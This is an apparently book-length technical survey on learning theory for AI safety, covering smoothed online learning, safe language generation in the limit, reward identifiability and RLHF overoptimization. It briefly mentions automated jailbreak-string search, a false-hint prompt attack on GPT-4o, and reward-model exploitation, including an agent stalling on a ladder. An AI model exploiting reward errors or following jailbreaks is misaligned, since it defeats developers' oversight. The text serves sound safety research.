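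To rule this out, Haghtalab and colleagues compare smoothed inputs with a larger pool of uniform ones. Suppose the adversary draws an input uniformly from a set S that makes up a fraction σ of the domain. We could get the same result by making k uniform draws from the whole domain and picking one at random from those that landed in S. This fails only if all k draws miss S, which has probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. With σ = 1/1,000 and 1,000 rounds, about 69,000 draws per round reduce the total chance of failure to about 10⁻²⁷. So the adversary's inputs almost certainly lie within a pool of independent uniform draws, however it reacts to the learner. Such a pool rarely has many points in a small region chosen beforehand, so the adversary's inputs are unlikely to cluster there either.

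The lower bound also uses thresholds. The interval is divided into 1/σ cells, and the adversary can draw uniformly from any cell it chooses. This amounts to the unrestricted game on 1/σ items, where thresholds have Littlestone dimension log₂(1/σ). The log(1/σ) in the regret bound is therefore the number of halvings in the earlier example, so making σ a million times smaller adds only about 20 halvings.

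How much could we relax the limit on the adversary? Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, replace the condition μ(A) ≤ μ₀(A)/σ, where μ₀ is the base distribution, with

μ(A) ≤ ρ(μ₀(A)).

Here ρ can be any non-decreasing function that goes to zero as its argument does. They proved that a family of permitted distributions allows low regret on every class of finite VC dimension exactly when it satisfies this condition for some μ₀ and ρ. If it doesn't, then for some fixed ε > 0 the adversary can put probability at least ε on any one of infinitely many disjoint regions. It can then order these regions like the rational numbers, with another region between any two, and play the halving game on them forever. So a restriction that makes thresholds learnable under every ordering of the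 inputs also makes every class of finite VC dimension learnable.

### Unknown base distributions and limited computation

The learner in the threshold example measured the gap by its length, which works because the base distribution is uniform. For any other known base distribution, it could measure the gap by its probability under that distribution, and the same bound would hold. But a learner that doesn't know the base distribution can't do this, and it can perform much worse as a result.

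Blanchard (2024) uses the halving adversary in a proof in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*. Before the game, the adversary flips coins to fix the labels for a long run of halvings, which also fixes the midpoints it will query. The base distribution puts probability σ on a point whose label is already known and spreads the rest evenly over those midpoints. In each round, the adversary shows the next midpoint with a small probability, and otherwise the known point. This satisfies the smoothness condition, but the adversary can still choose its queries as precisely as it could without the condition. With σ = 1/1,000 and a million rounds, every learner that doesn't know the base distribution makes at least about 2,600 expected mistakes on some sequence of this kind, while a learner that knows it would make at most 30.

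Learning is still possible, since 2,600 mistakes in a million rounds is an error rate of about 0.3%. Blanchard's algorithm repeatedly rebuilds its representatives from the inputs already seen. Its regret is about √(dT/σ) for arbitrary labels, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) describes the results without a known base distribution as essentially the same as those with one. That is right about which classes are learnable, but the dependence on σ is far worse without a known base distribution, with 1/σ instead of log(1/σ).

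Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, found a similar gap when the learner predicts probabilities. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the learner gave to the label that occurs, so the loss from a confident mistake has no upper limit. Under realizability, regret still grows more slowly than T, but their lower bound shows that not knowing the base distribution unavoidably increases regret in general.

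Requiring the learner to be computationally efficient makes the problem harder still. Haghtalab and colleagues' set of representatives can be far too large to handle, whereas practical methods fit one hypothesis to the data at a time. Theorists model such methods as an oracle that returns the hypothesis with the lowest loss on any data set. In 2016 Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren proved that this oracle does not make online learning efficient against an unrestricted adversary, even for finite classes. The oracle does help against smoothed adversaries. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* gives an efficient algorithm with regret of about √(dT/√σ) when the base distribution is known. The paper also proves that any algorithm that runs in time well below √(d/σ) can suffer regret of order √(T√(d/σ)), so some dependence of this kind on σ is unavoidable for efficient algorithms.

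Until recently, no efficient algorithm could handle both an unknown base distribution and arbitrary labels. A learner that always follows the hypothesis with the best record so far can do badly. Suppose there is only one input and two hypotheses, "always 0" and "always 1". If an adversary always reveals the label that the learner's current hypothesis gets wrong, the learner is wrong in every round, while the better hypothesis is wrong in at most half of them. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding Gaussian noise to the objective before each fit, so that a single label rarely determines which hypothesis is chosen. The algorithm makes one call to the oracle per round and does not need to know σ. Its regret is about d√(T/σ), which is only a factor of √d worse than the best possible.

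These regret bounds become enormous on a domain like text. An attacker who can type an exact prompt puts probability 1 on a single input, so σ is 1/N relative to the uniform distribution over N prompts. For prompts of 20 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) from a vocabulary of 50,000, N is about 10⁹⁴. The table gives the number of rounds after which each bound falls below T, the regret of a learner that is always wrong when some hypothesis is always right. The calculations use d = 1 and leave out constants and logarithmic factors in T.

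| Base distribution | Computation | Approximate regret | Rounds needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Unlimited | √(dT log(1/σ)) | Hundreds | Haghtalab and colleagues |
| Known | Efficient, with oracle | √(dT/√σ) | 10⁴⁷ | *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* |
| Unknown | Unlimited | √(dT/σ) | 10⁹⁴ | Blanchard |
| Unknown | Efficient, with oracle | d√(T/σ) | 10⁹⁴ | Voitovych and colleagues |

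Only the first bound would be useful here, and it requires a known base distribution and unlimited computation. Using ordinary text as the base distribution would not help against attackers, because a gibberish string that breaks a model may be even rarer in ordinary text than among uniformly random strings. Smoothness is more plausible for ordinary users, who word the same request in many different ways.

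### Does a hard-to-compute worst case make alignment unpredictable?

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, apply the Littlestone dimension to language models. They treat the safe responses to forbidden requests as a class of hypotheses, each of which labels tokens by whether they belong to the response. A model answering such a request is then an online learner. If the right response is in the class, the best mistake bound any learner can guarantee is the class's Littlestone dimension. Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2017 that, under a common conjecture in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this dimension within a constant factor, even when given a complete table of the class.

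Spelda and Stritecky infer that nobody can predict, before a model answers, how many mistakes it will make. They add that this includes attackers who can only prompt the model and check whether individual tokens belong to safe responses. They call this "safety symmetry" and think it favours responsible users, because developers can still test and repair the model.

The hardness result is about the maximum number of mistakes over all sequences of inputs, which may have little to do with the number on any particular kind of sequence. For thresholds, we know that the maximum is infinite, but a learner makes at most 15 expected mistakes in 1,000 i.i.d. rounds. We can also estimate how often a model fails on typical prompts without knowing any dimension. If we sample 10,000 prompts independently and judge the responses, the observed failure rate will be within two percentage points of the true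 one with probability above 99.9%. For prompts that are σ-smooth relative to the sampled distribution, the failure rate is at most 1/σ times the rate on the sampled distribution. Manurangsi and Rubinstein's hardness result also covers the VC dimension, yet a test set is enough to predict an ordinary classifier's error on i.i.d. data, so mistakes can be predictable even when the dimension is hard to compute.

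Even in the worst case, a useful bound is easy to compute. Given a table of N safe responses, a learner can always predict the label that matches most of the responses that fit the labels so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or 19 for a million responses. It is harder to find out how much lower the optimal bound is. However, the theorem only shows that some classes are hard. Spelda and Stritecky describe how to construct a hard class from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's proof, but they don't show that the safe responses of an actual model have this structure.

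Spelda and Stritecky's experiments do not fill this gap. They chose a 13-token sentence as the safe answer to a question about the hardness result and took its length as the mistake bound. But length does not determine the Littlestone dimension, since a class with only one response has dimension 0 however long that response is. When the prompt included the source paper, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash began their answers with the exact sentence, and Spelda and Stritecky counted this as a correct prediction of the mistake bound. This result shows that the models could copy a sentence from a document, but it does not measure how many mistakes they make.

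Attackers choose their inputs, so a worst-case analysis is appropriate for them. However, an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and can look for it without computing the maximum number of mistakes. The adversary in the threshold game, for example, queries the middle of the gap. Spelda and Stritecky accept that attacks remain possible, and argue only that it is hard to steer a model towards the precise opposite of a safe response. Two attacks they discuss did not require an estimate of the Littlestone dimension. One, which they cite, is an automated search that finds strings of text that make models comply with harmful requests. In the other, they themselves got a wrong answer from GPT-4o by putting a false hint in the prompt.

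## Generating permitted outputs while avoiding forbidden ones

A chatbot mainly has to produce acceptable text, which can be easier than deciding exactly which texts are acceptable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can generate in the limit from any countable list of infinite candidate sets, even when an adversary chooses the order of the examples. Safe generation also requires the outputs to stay outside a set of harmful strings. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) argue that this requirement makes generation at least as hard as identification.

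### Why generation escapes Gold's obstacle

Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate the difference between identification and generation with arithmetic progressions of integers. Some candidate targets start at a number and rise forever in equal steps, while others run forever in both directions. No learner can identify every target in this class, because the adversary can keep extending the examples downwards, much as it extends them upwards in Gold's proof. But generation is easy. After seeing 7 and 10, a learner can safely output 13, 16 and 19, because every progression in the class that contains 7 and 10 also contains them.

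A learner can't always have such certainty. Suppose each candidate is a rising progression plus any finite set of extra integers. All the examples so far might be extras, so no unseen number is sure to be in the target. But because the extras are finite, the adversary must eventually show two members of the progression that are larger than every extra. From then on, the two largest examples will always come from the progression, and a learner that continues their pattern will always be right, although it can't tell when it has reached this point.

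In a general list L₁, L₂, L₃, …, a candidate that strictly contains the target may come before it, and no example will ever rule that candidate out. A learner that generates from the first candidate that fits the examples can therefore fail. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner is designed to choose smaller sets. They call a candidate critical if it fits the examples and is a subset of every earlier candidate that fits them. In round t, the learner finds the last critical candidate among the first t and outputs an unseen member of it.

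Suppose the list begins with the positive integers, the even numbers and the multiples of 4, and the target is the even numbers. After the examples 4, 8 and 16, all three candidates are critical. The learner generates from the multiples of 4 and outputs 12, which is valid because it is even. If the adversary then shows 6, this rules out the multiples of 4.

This method works because only finitely many candidates come before the target. Those that lack some member of the target drop out when that member appears, and the others contain the whole target. Once all the former have dropped out, the target is critical, and every later critical candidate lies inside it. Every member of a subset of the target is a valid output, so the learner doesn't need to know which candidate is the target. A program can follow this method without checking whether one infinite set contains another, by comparing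 the candidates on only the first m strings and raising m until it finds something to output.

### Errors before the learner succeeds

With a finite list of candidates, the number of examples a learner needs is fixed in advance. Let m* be the largest number of strings shared by any group of candidates that has only finitely many strings in common. After m* + 1 different examples, the candidates that still fit must share infinitely many strings, and the learner can safely output those.

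In general, there is no such bound for infinite lists. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) gives the example of the class of sets that contain all but a finite number of strings. A learner can generate from this class in the limit, but an adversary can make it wrong for any number of rounds by choosing the learner's early outputs as the exceptions. If the exceptions are harmful strings, the learner may produce all of them before it succeeds. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues found in *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* that even for regular languages, the number of examples needed can be infeasibly large.

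One can also count a learner's mistakes instead of asking when they stop. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gives a learner that makes at most log₂ N mistakes on a list of N candidates, or 9 for a list of 1,000. Every candidate starts with weight 1, and the learner outputs the unseen string for which the candidates containing it have the greatest total weight. When the next example arrives, the learner drops the candidates that lack it and doubles the weight of those that contain it but not the learner's last output. Because the learner chose the string with the most weight, the total weight of all candidates never rises above its starting value of N. Each mistake doubles the target's weight, so there can be at most log₂ N mistakes. On an infinite list, a similar learner makes on the order of log i mistakes when the target is the i-th candidate.

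*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) relaxes the standard further by allowing errors to continue forever, as long as their rate goes to zero. This makes generation possible for some collections that no learner can generate from in the limit. By Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, such collections must be uncountable.

### Covering the whole target

A learner that keeps moving to smaller sets may eventually generate from only a small part of the target. Kalavasis and colleagues asked whether a learner can generate with breadth, meaning that the set of outputs it could produce eventually matches the unseen members of the target exactly. They proved that, for a wide range of generators, this is impossible for any collection that no learner can identify in the limit, even when the examples are i.i.d.

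Their proof turns a generator with breadth into an identifier. Any string that is not among the examples and that the generator could not produce must lie outside the target, so the generator would supply the negative examples that the data lack. The proof requires being able to check whether a generator could produce a given string, which is possible for any model that writes one token at a time. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju, and Kalavasis and colleagues, later removed this requirement for collections that violate a variant of the tell-tale condition.

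Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that, on i.i.d. data and without breadth, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner fails with a probability that falls exponentially in the number of examples n. We can see why from the proof above. If the target is the z-th candidate, the learner needs to see at most z − 1 particular strings, one for each earlier candidate that lacks part of the target. If each of these strings has probability at least p, then for n ≥ z

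probability of failure ≤ (z − 1)(1 − p)ⁿ.

With z = 100 and p = 0.001, the bound is about 2 in 10 million after 20,000 draws. If p is instead one in a million, bringing the bound down to one in a million takes about 18 million draws. The learner isn't given z or p, so it can't calculate how many draws it needs.

When a collection is identifiable, a learner can achieve breadth at an almost exponential rate, with a failure probability of order e^(−g(n)) for any chosen function g that grows more slowly than n. For other collections, no learner's failure probability goes to zero on every distribution. Replacing the adversary with i.i.d. draws therefore does not make breadth achievable for these collections, just as it did not make them identifiable. If examples are labelled as members or non-members, however, a learner can achieve breadth on every countable collection at an exponential rate by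 first identifying the target with Gold's method.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the obstacle to breadth remains even if the generator is allowed to miss finitely many members of the target, provided that its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. But Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei later found a learner that eventually makes no errors and still covers a substantial fraction of the target.

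### Adding a harmful set

In the safety version, the adversary picks a target set K from one list and a harmful set H from another. It then shows strings labelled 1 if they come from K and 0 if they come from H, and must eventually show every member of both sets. For example, K might contain all fluent answers and H all dangerous instructions. A fluent answer that gives dangerous instructions belongs to both sets, so it will eventually appear with both labels.

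The safe outputs are the members of K \ H, those in K but not in H. If there are infinitely many of them, the learner must eventually output only unseen ones. If there are finitely many or none, it must eventually output only a special symbol ⊥, which signals that it has nothing safe to generate.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues first show that a learner cannot always identify the safe set K \ H. In their construction, K is the set of all integers, and H contains 0 and the positive even numbers. H may also contain the negative numbers from −1 down to some −a, or all the negative numbers. The adversary starts as though no negative number were harmful and waits for the learner to name the safe set for that case. It then labels −1 harmful and waits for the learner to name the new safe set, then does the same with −2, −3 and so on. If the learner never names one of these sets, the adversary labels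 no more negative numbers harmful, and the learner fails on that set. Otherwise every negative number turns out to be harmful, the safe set is the positive odd numbers, and the learner has named wrong sets infinitely often.

Labelled non-members make identification possible in Gold's model, but the harmful examples don't help here because the learner lacks reliable positive labels. A label of 1 on −3 means only that −3 is in K, and a label of 0 may follow later. Even a learner that knew K in advance would have to identify H from its members alone, and the candidates for H form an infinite chain of sets together with their union, as in Gold's proof. Anastasopoulos and colleagues give a different reason, that some strings may belong to neither K nor H and so the learner never sees them labelled. That cannot be the reason in their own construction, where K contains every integer, so every unsafe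 integer is in H and eventually appears with the label 0.

In this example, a learner can generate safely from the first round by outputting unseen positive odd numbers, which are safe whichever candidates the adversary has chosen.

### The reduction from identification

For safe generation, Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue by reduction. They assume a safe generator that works on every pair of lists, and use it to build a learner that identifies any target. Since Gold proved that no such learner exists, the safe generator could not exist either. In round t, their learner does the following:

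1. It keeps those of the first t candidates that fit the examples.
2. It compares candidates Lᵢ and Lⱼ by running the safe generator on t made-up examples, with Lᵢ as the target and Lⱼ as the harmful set. If the output is in Lᵢ but not in Lⱼ, then Lᵢ does not lie inside Lⱼ. Otherwise, the learner concludes that it does.
3. It sorts the candidates so that each comes before any larger set that contains it, and names the first.

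The proof assumes that after some single time the safe generator is right about every pair of candidates. Each pair has such a time, but there may be infinitely many pairs, and their times may have no upper limit. Because new candidates keep entering the comparison, the learner may in every round compare some pair before the safe generator is right about it. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same distinction for ordinary generation, where each target can have a finite convergence time although no single time works for all of them.

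Correct comparisons would not be enough either. The proof also assumes that, by some time, every candidate that could come before the target has dropped out. In the progressions example with all the integers as the target, the integers from −a upwards form a smaller set for every a, and infinitely many of these sets fit any finite collection of examples. If the adversary extends the examples downwards slowly enough, the learner's list will always contain one of these sets, sorted ahead of the target, so the learner will never name the target.

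A better sorting method could not repair the reduction. The learner runs the safe generator only on candidates it already knows, so it learns how those candidates are related but not which one is the target. Gold's theorem applies to any learner that is a function of the examples, even one with every inclusion between the candidates built in. The reduction therefore does not prove that safe generation is impossible. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, published four months later, cites the safety paper for one of several variants of generation and does not dispute its result.

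### How much depends on the signal

The conclusion is still correct, and a direct argument proves it. Let K be all the integers, and let H be either the integers up to some n or all the integers. The adversary labels integers up to 1 as harmful until the learner outputs a number instead of ⊥. The learner must eventually do so, because all the integers above 1 are still safe. The adversary then raises the limit to 2, waits for another number, and continues in this way. In the end every integer is harmful, so the learner should have settled on ⊥, but it has output numbers infinitely often. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove a more general result that holds even if the learner can query whether a given candidate for K lies inside a given candidate for H.

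This argument depends on the rule about ⊥. If the learner may output anything when K \ H is finite or empty, it can choose an unseen number above the largest harmful number seen so far. That works whenever H has a largest member, and otherwise any output is allowed.

More generally, without the rule, a learner with unlimited computing power can always succeed if it knows one of the two sets. If it knows K, it considers only candidates for H that leave infinitely many safe outputs, and picks the first that fits the harmful examples. Its choice eventually settles on a set that contains all of H, so any output in K but outside that set is safe. If the learner knows H, it can ignore all examples in H and apply Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method to each candidate for K with H removed.

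When the learner knows neither set, safe generation can fail even without the rule. Anastasopoulos and colleagues also claim this, but they rely on the same reduction. A separate construction confirms it. Suppose there is a red number for each positive integer and a blue number for every integer. At stage n, the adversary presents a target that contains the red numbers 1 to n and all the blue numbers, with the blue numbers up to n harmful. It shows all n red numbers and waits for the learner to output a blue one. The learner must eventually output one, because all the unseen safe outputs are blue. The adversary then moves to stage n + 1. If every stage ends, K contains all the red and blue numbers, and H contains all the blue ones. Infinitely many red numbers are then safe, but the learner has output harmful blue numbers infinitely often.

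### Undecidability and success in the limit

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also argue that undecidability can prevent safe generation even when the learner can identify both K and H. They let K be the natural numbers, and let H be either all of K or all of K except 0, depending on whether a given program halts. No program can decide in every case whether K \ H is empty. But K \ H has at most one member in both cases, so the correct output is always ⊥, and the learner doesn't need to know whether the program halts.

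A learner that only has to be right in the limit could answer the halting question anyway, by assuming that the program never halts and changing its answer once if the program does. But by a standard result in computability theory, no program can correctly determine in the limit whether K \ H is infinite for all pairs of decidable sets K and H. Undecidability can therefore prevent a program from following the rule about ⊥, although the paper's example does not show this. This limit does not apply to learners with unlimited computing power.

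### When safe generation is possible

Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that safe generation is possible if every candidate for K has infinitely many members outside every candidate for H. The learner uses Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method to choose a set that eventually lies inside K. It also needs a set that eventually contains H, and can use the first candidate that fits the harmful examples. It then outputs an unseen string from the set chosen for K that is not in the set chosen for H, which the assumption guarantees exists. The red and blue numbers violate this assumption because the lists allow a target with only three red numbers to be paired with a harmful set that contains every blue number.

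They also say that safe generation is tractable when K and H have only finitely many strings in common, and take this as a sign that narrow definitions of safety are achievable. But this result depends on the rule that the learner may not output any string it has seen. The finitely many harmful strings in K all eventually appear among the examples of K, so an ordinary generator would succeed even if it ignored the harmful labels. A deployed language model is not bound by this rule and can repeat harmful text from its training data.

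Another of their informal conclusions is that defining harm too broadly can make the task intractable. However, if the learner knows H and infinitely many safe outputs remain, it can succeed no matter how large H is.

### Random examples and better labels

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* contains no results for i.i.d. data, but we can infer some from the arguments above. Suppose the examples of K and of H are i.i.d. draws from distributions whose supports are K and H. Such draws enumerate both sets with probability 1, so the positive result also holds here. The learner still needs to see only finitely many particular strings, so its failure probability falls exponentially as the number of draws grows.

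The impossibility also holds when the distributions are unrestricted. In the example where K is all the integers, we can make each further harmful number rare enough to appear late, as in the random-data version of Gold's theorem. However, if the learner knows the lower bounds on probabilities that Kapur and Bilardi's theorem requires, it can identify both K and H in suitable families of computable sets. With unlimited computing power, it can also follow the rule about ⊥.

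Better labels would help even without randomness. If a label of 1 meant that a string is safe, not just that it is in K, the examples with this label would list K \ H. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner could then generate from K \ H without seeing any harmful examples, if that set is infinite. If every string eventually appeared, correctly labeled as safe or unsafe, Gold's method would identify K \ H.

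### What follows for refusal training

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests by giving it examples of requests to answer and requests to decline. A refusal of this kind concerns a single request, whereas the symbol ⊥ means that K as a whole contains at most finitely many safe strings.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend ordinary generation to prompts, which the learner must complete with a valid continuation. Their guarantee requires every candidate set to contain arbitrarily long continuations of every prompt, so the learner never has to decide whether a valid one exists. A model that refuses only when necessary does have to decide this, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that no algorithm can do so for arbitrary prompts if it can only check whether particular strings belong to particular candidate sets. Safe generation with prompts would probably face similar obstacles,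 but Anastasopoulos and colleagues do not prove this.

Safety alone is easy to guarantee, because a model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. The impossibility results rule out a general method that, on every pair of lists, eventually produces neither harmful outputs nor unnecessary uses of ⊥. They leave open whether a method can succeed on the sets that matter in practice, or can keep errors rare.

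In refusal training, developers normally intend the answers they mark as acceptable to be safe. If all of them are safe, the examples list safe outputs directly. The harder problem returns when some of those answers are harmful in ways nobody noticed, because the label then means only that an answer looked acceptable.

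## Learning values from behaviour and comparisons

Labels that mark answers as acceptable or forbidden do not show which acceptable answer is best. In reward learning, the learner tries to infer this from what people do or prefer. It estimates a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and then looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises reward. When the evidence is a record of someone's behaviour, researchers call the method inverse reinforcement learning.

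### Behaviour fits many combinations of values and errors

People often fail to do what would best serve their goals, so their behaviour depends on how well they plan as well as on what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent planning as a function p, called the planner, that turns a reward function R into a policy. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows π completely, so it can predict what the person would do in every situation.

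Even then, every reward function R fits, because there is always a planner that turns R into π. One such planner produces π whatever reward it receives. Suppose that someone always takes the stairs although there is a lift. They may prefer the stairs and plan well, prefer the lift but always pick the worse option, or have no preference and follow a habit. Asking them does not settle the matter by itself, because their answer is also behaviour and may come from the same faulty planner.

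Here, different reward functions lead to exactly the same behaviour, so no data model lets a learner distinguish them, even one with random sampling or observations of the person in more environments. In Gold's model, by contrast, two different targets never have the same complete list of members, and the adversary makes the learner fail by controlling the order in which members appear.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that the resulting regret can be large. Whatever policy the learner follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. For example, in a single choice between two actions with rewards from −1 to 1, either action could have a regret of 2, and tossing a coin could have an average regret of 1.

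### Why simplicity does not single out the right pair

Horning's learner and Chater and Vitányi's both relied on a prior, and a prior that favours simple explanations might seem to help here too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They then give three pairs that explain any policy π:

- a reward of 0 for everything, with a planner that always produces π;
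- a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 otherwise, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
- a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 otherwise, with a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any program for a planner-reward pair that explains π can also compute π by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines of code then turn π into any of the pairs on the list. The shortest program for each of these pairs is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that explains π, but none of the pairs on the list is a useful guide to what the person wants.

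Another simple pair reverses the person's values. It replaces R with −R and uses a planner that flips the sign of the reward before planning, so the two changes cancel. This pair is at most a few bits longer than the original. It may still be less probable, since under a prior that halves with every extra bit, ten extra bits would make it about 1,000 times less likely than the right pair. The pairs on the list are a more serious problem. If the right pair is even 100 bits longer than they are, they are about 10³⁰ times more likely under this prior, and observing more behaviour cannot change that ratio.

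Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the right pair needs many more bits, but they offer this as a conjecture. To separate people's biases from their wishes, a description has to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time, so the policy alone does not determine them. The theorems about simplicity also depend on the programming language, because a contrived language could give the right pair a one-character name.

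People nevertheless often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that come neither from observation nor from a preference for simplicity, and call these normative assumptions. One candidate is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out both the reversed pair and a planner that ignores the reward.

### What demonstrations and comparisons leave undetermined

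Even a learner that knows how people plan may be unable to work out their reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) determine how much uncertainty about the reward function remains after each kind of feedback, when the learner has unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce it. In their setting, each action moves the agent from a state s to a next state s′ with fixed probabilities, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, for some γ below 1.

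Two kinds of change to the reward often go undetected. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. In effect, the agent receives a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Redistribution changes the rewards for the next states an action may lead to but keeps their average the same.

| Feedback | What it leaves undetermined |
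|---|---|
| Policy of a perfect planner who sometimes takes each of the best actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Policy of a planner who takes better actions more often, by a known formula | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of behaviour | Only the rewards for impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments of behaviour | Rewards for impossible moves and the overall scale; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and the position of zero |

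Surprisingly, noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. Skalse and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring a fragment with total reward G₂ to one with total reward G₁ is

1/(1 + e^(−β(G₂ − G₁))),

where β measures the person's reliability. Take three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 3. Someone who never errs would rank them in the same way if the last were worth 10. With β = 1, a noisy judge prefers the last outcome to the middle one 88% of the time if it is worth 3, and 99.99% of the time if it is worth 10. The difference matters when there is risk. A 20% chance of the last outcome, with the first outcome otherwise, is worth 0.6 in one case and 2 in the other, while the middle outcome is worth 1 for certain.

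As in Kapur and Bilardi's theorem, randomness helps because the learner knows something about the probabilities. A judge who picks the worse option 10% of the time, however large the gap, would reveal only the order of the options. A learner who applied the formula with β = 1 would infer from these choices that every gap is ln 9, or about 2.2.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Potential shaping does not change which policy is optimal in any environment. Redistribution does not change it in the environment where the learner got its data, but it can in others. Suppose that an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and that its true reward is 0 in both cases. A reward of +100 for A and −100 for B fits the same data. If the action leads to A 60% of the time in a new environment, its expected reward under this learned reward is +20 instead of 0. Skalse and colleagues prove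 that redistribution can give an action any value wherever its transition probabilities have changed, if rewards may depend on the next state. Learners can reduce the ambiguity by using data from several environments or by combining kinds of feedback that leave different aspects of the reward undetermined.

### When the model of choice is wrong

These results assume that the learner has a correct model of how people choose. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a common error. Standard methods assume that people compare two clips of behaviour by the reward earned within each clip. But people also think about what comes next, so they prefer a clip in which the agent moves towards a goal, and the learner may then treat progress as valuable in itself. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. In 2017, Paul Christiano and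 colleagues trained an agent to play this game from human comparisons, and it stalled at the top of the ladder.

In an example from Van Roy, an agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with reward −1, reaches a goal with a large reward and returns to the common state. Suppose that leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average and the goal's reward is 20. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward for the intermediate state is +1 instead of −1, staying there earns a learned reward of 1 per step, while completing rounds earns about 0.21. The agent therefore stays in the intermediate state, where its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

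More comparisons of the same kind would not correct this, but a better model of choice might. In 2024, Henrik Marklund and Van Roy proposed one that scores a clip by its reward plus the estimated value of its final state.

Comparisons can also remove a source of error. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies numerical ratings that include an unknown offset for each prompt, as when raters give lower marks to every answer to a hard question. Subtracting the ratings of two answers to the same prompt cancels the offset, so realizability has to hold only for the part of the reward that distinguishes between answers. But when the offsets are small, learning from the original ratings can work better, because subtracting may make the estimates more variable.

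### A small average error and a large regret

Even if the feedback determines the reward and the learner's model of people is right, the distribution of the data still matters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses from a language model, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, which changes the distribution of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the reward model's accuracy on the original distribution does not guarantee good behaviour on the new one.

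Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model is exactly right except about one response, which makes up 0.1% of the data. That response has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 1, so the average error is only 0.001. If the best response has a true reward of 0.99, an optimizer that can choose any response will pick the bad one, with a regret of 0.99. Testing the reward model on 1,000 random responses would miss the error 37% of the time.

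Greater accuracy does help if we fix the distribution first. Suppose there are finitely many responses and each makes up at least a fraction p of the data. If the average error is ε, the errors on the best response and the chosen one add up to at most ε/p, so the regret is also at most ε/p. With p = 1%, an average error of 0.0001 guarantees a regret of at most 0.01.

No average error ε, however small, is safe for every distribution, because a distribution that gives the bad response probability ε allows nearly maximal regret. The guarantee for a fixed distribution is of little use for text. There are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻⁹⁴, and ε would have to be even smaller.

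The data in this example are i.i.d., but the optimizer acts much like an adversary who picks inputs. This is because it searches for responses with a high predicted reward, which include those the reward model overrates.

### Limiting how far the policy can move

Between these extremes, we can limit how much more likely the new policy makes any response. Let D(y) be the probability of response y in the data, π(y) its probability under the new policy, and e(y) the reward model's error on it. If π(y) ≤ D(y)/σ for every y, then

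Σ π(y)|e(y)| ≤ (1/σ) Σ D(y)|e(y)|,

so the expected error under the new policy is at most 1/σ times the average error in the data.

In the example, σ = 0.1 limits the bad response to 1% of outputs and the expected error to 0.01. With σ = 0.001, the policy may produce only the bad response, and the bound is useless.

The same limit also bounds regret, which is how much less true reward the policy that maximizes the learned reward within the limit earns than the one that maximizes the true reward within it. An error on y affects regret only in proportion to the difference between the two policies' probabilities of y. That difference is at most D(y)/σ, so the regret is at most ε/σ.

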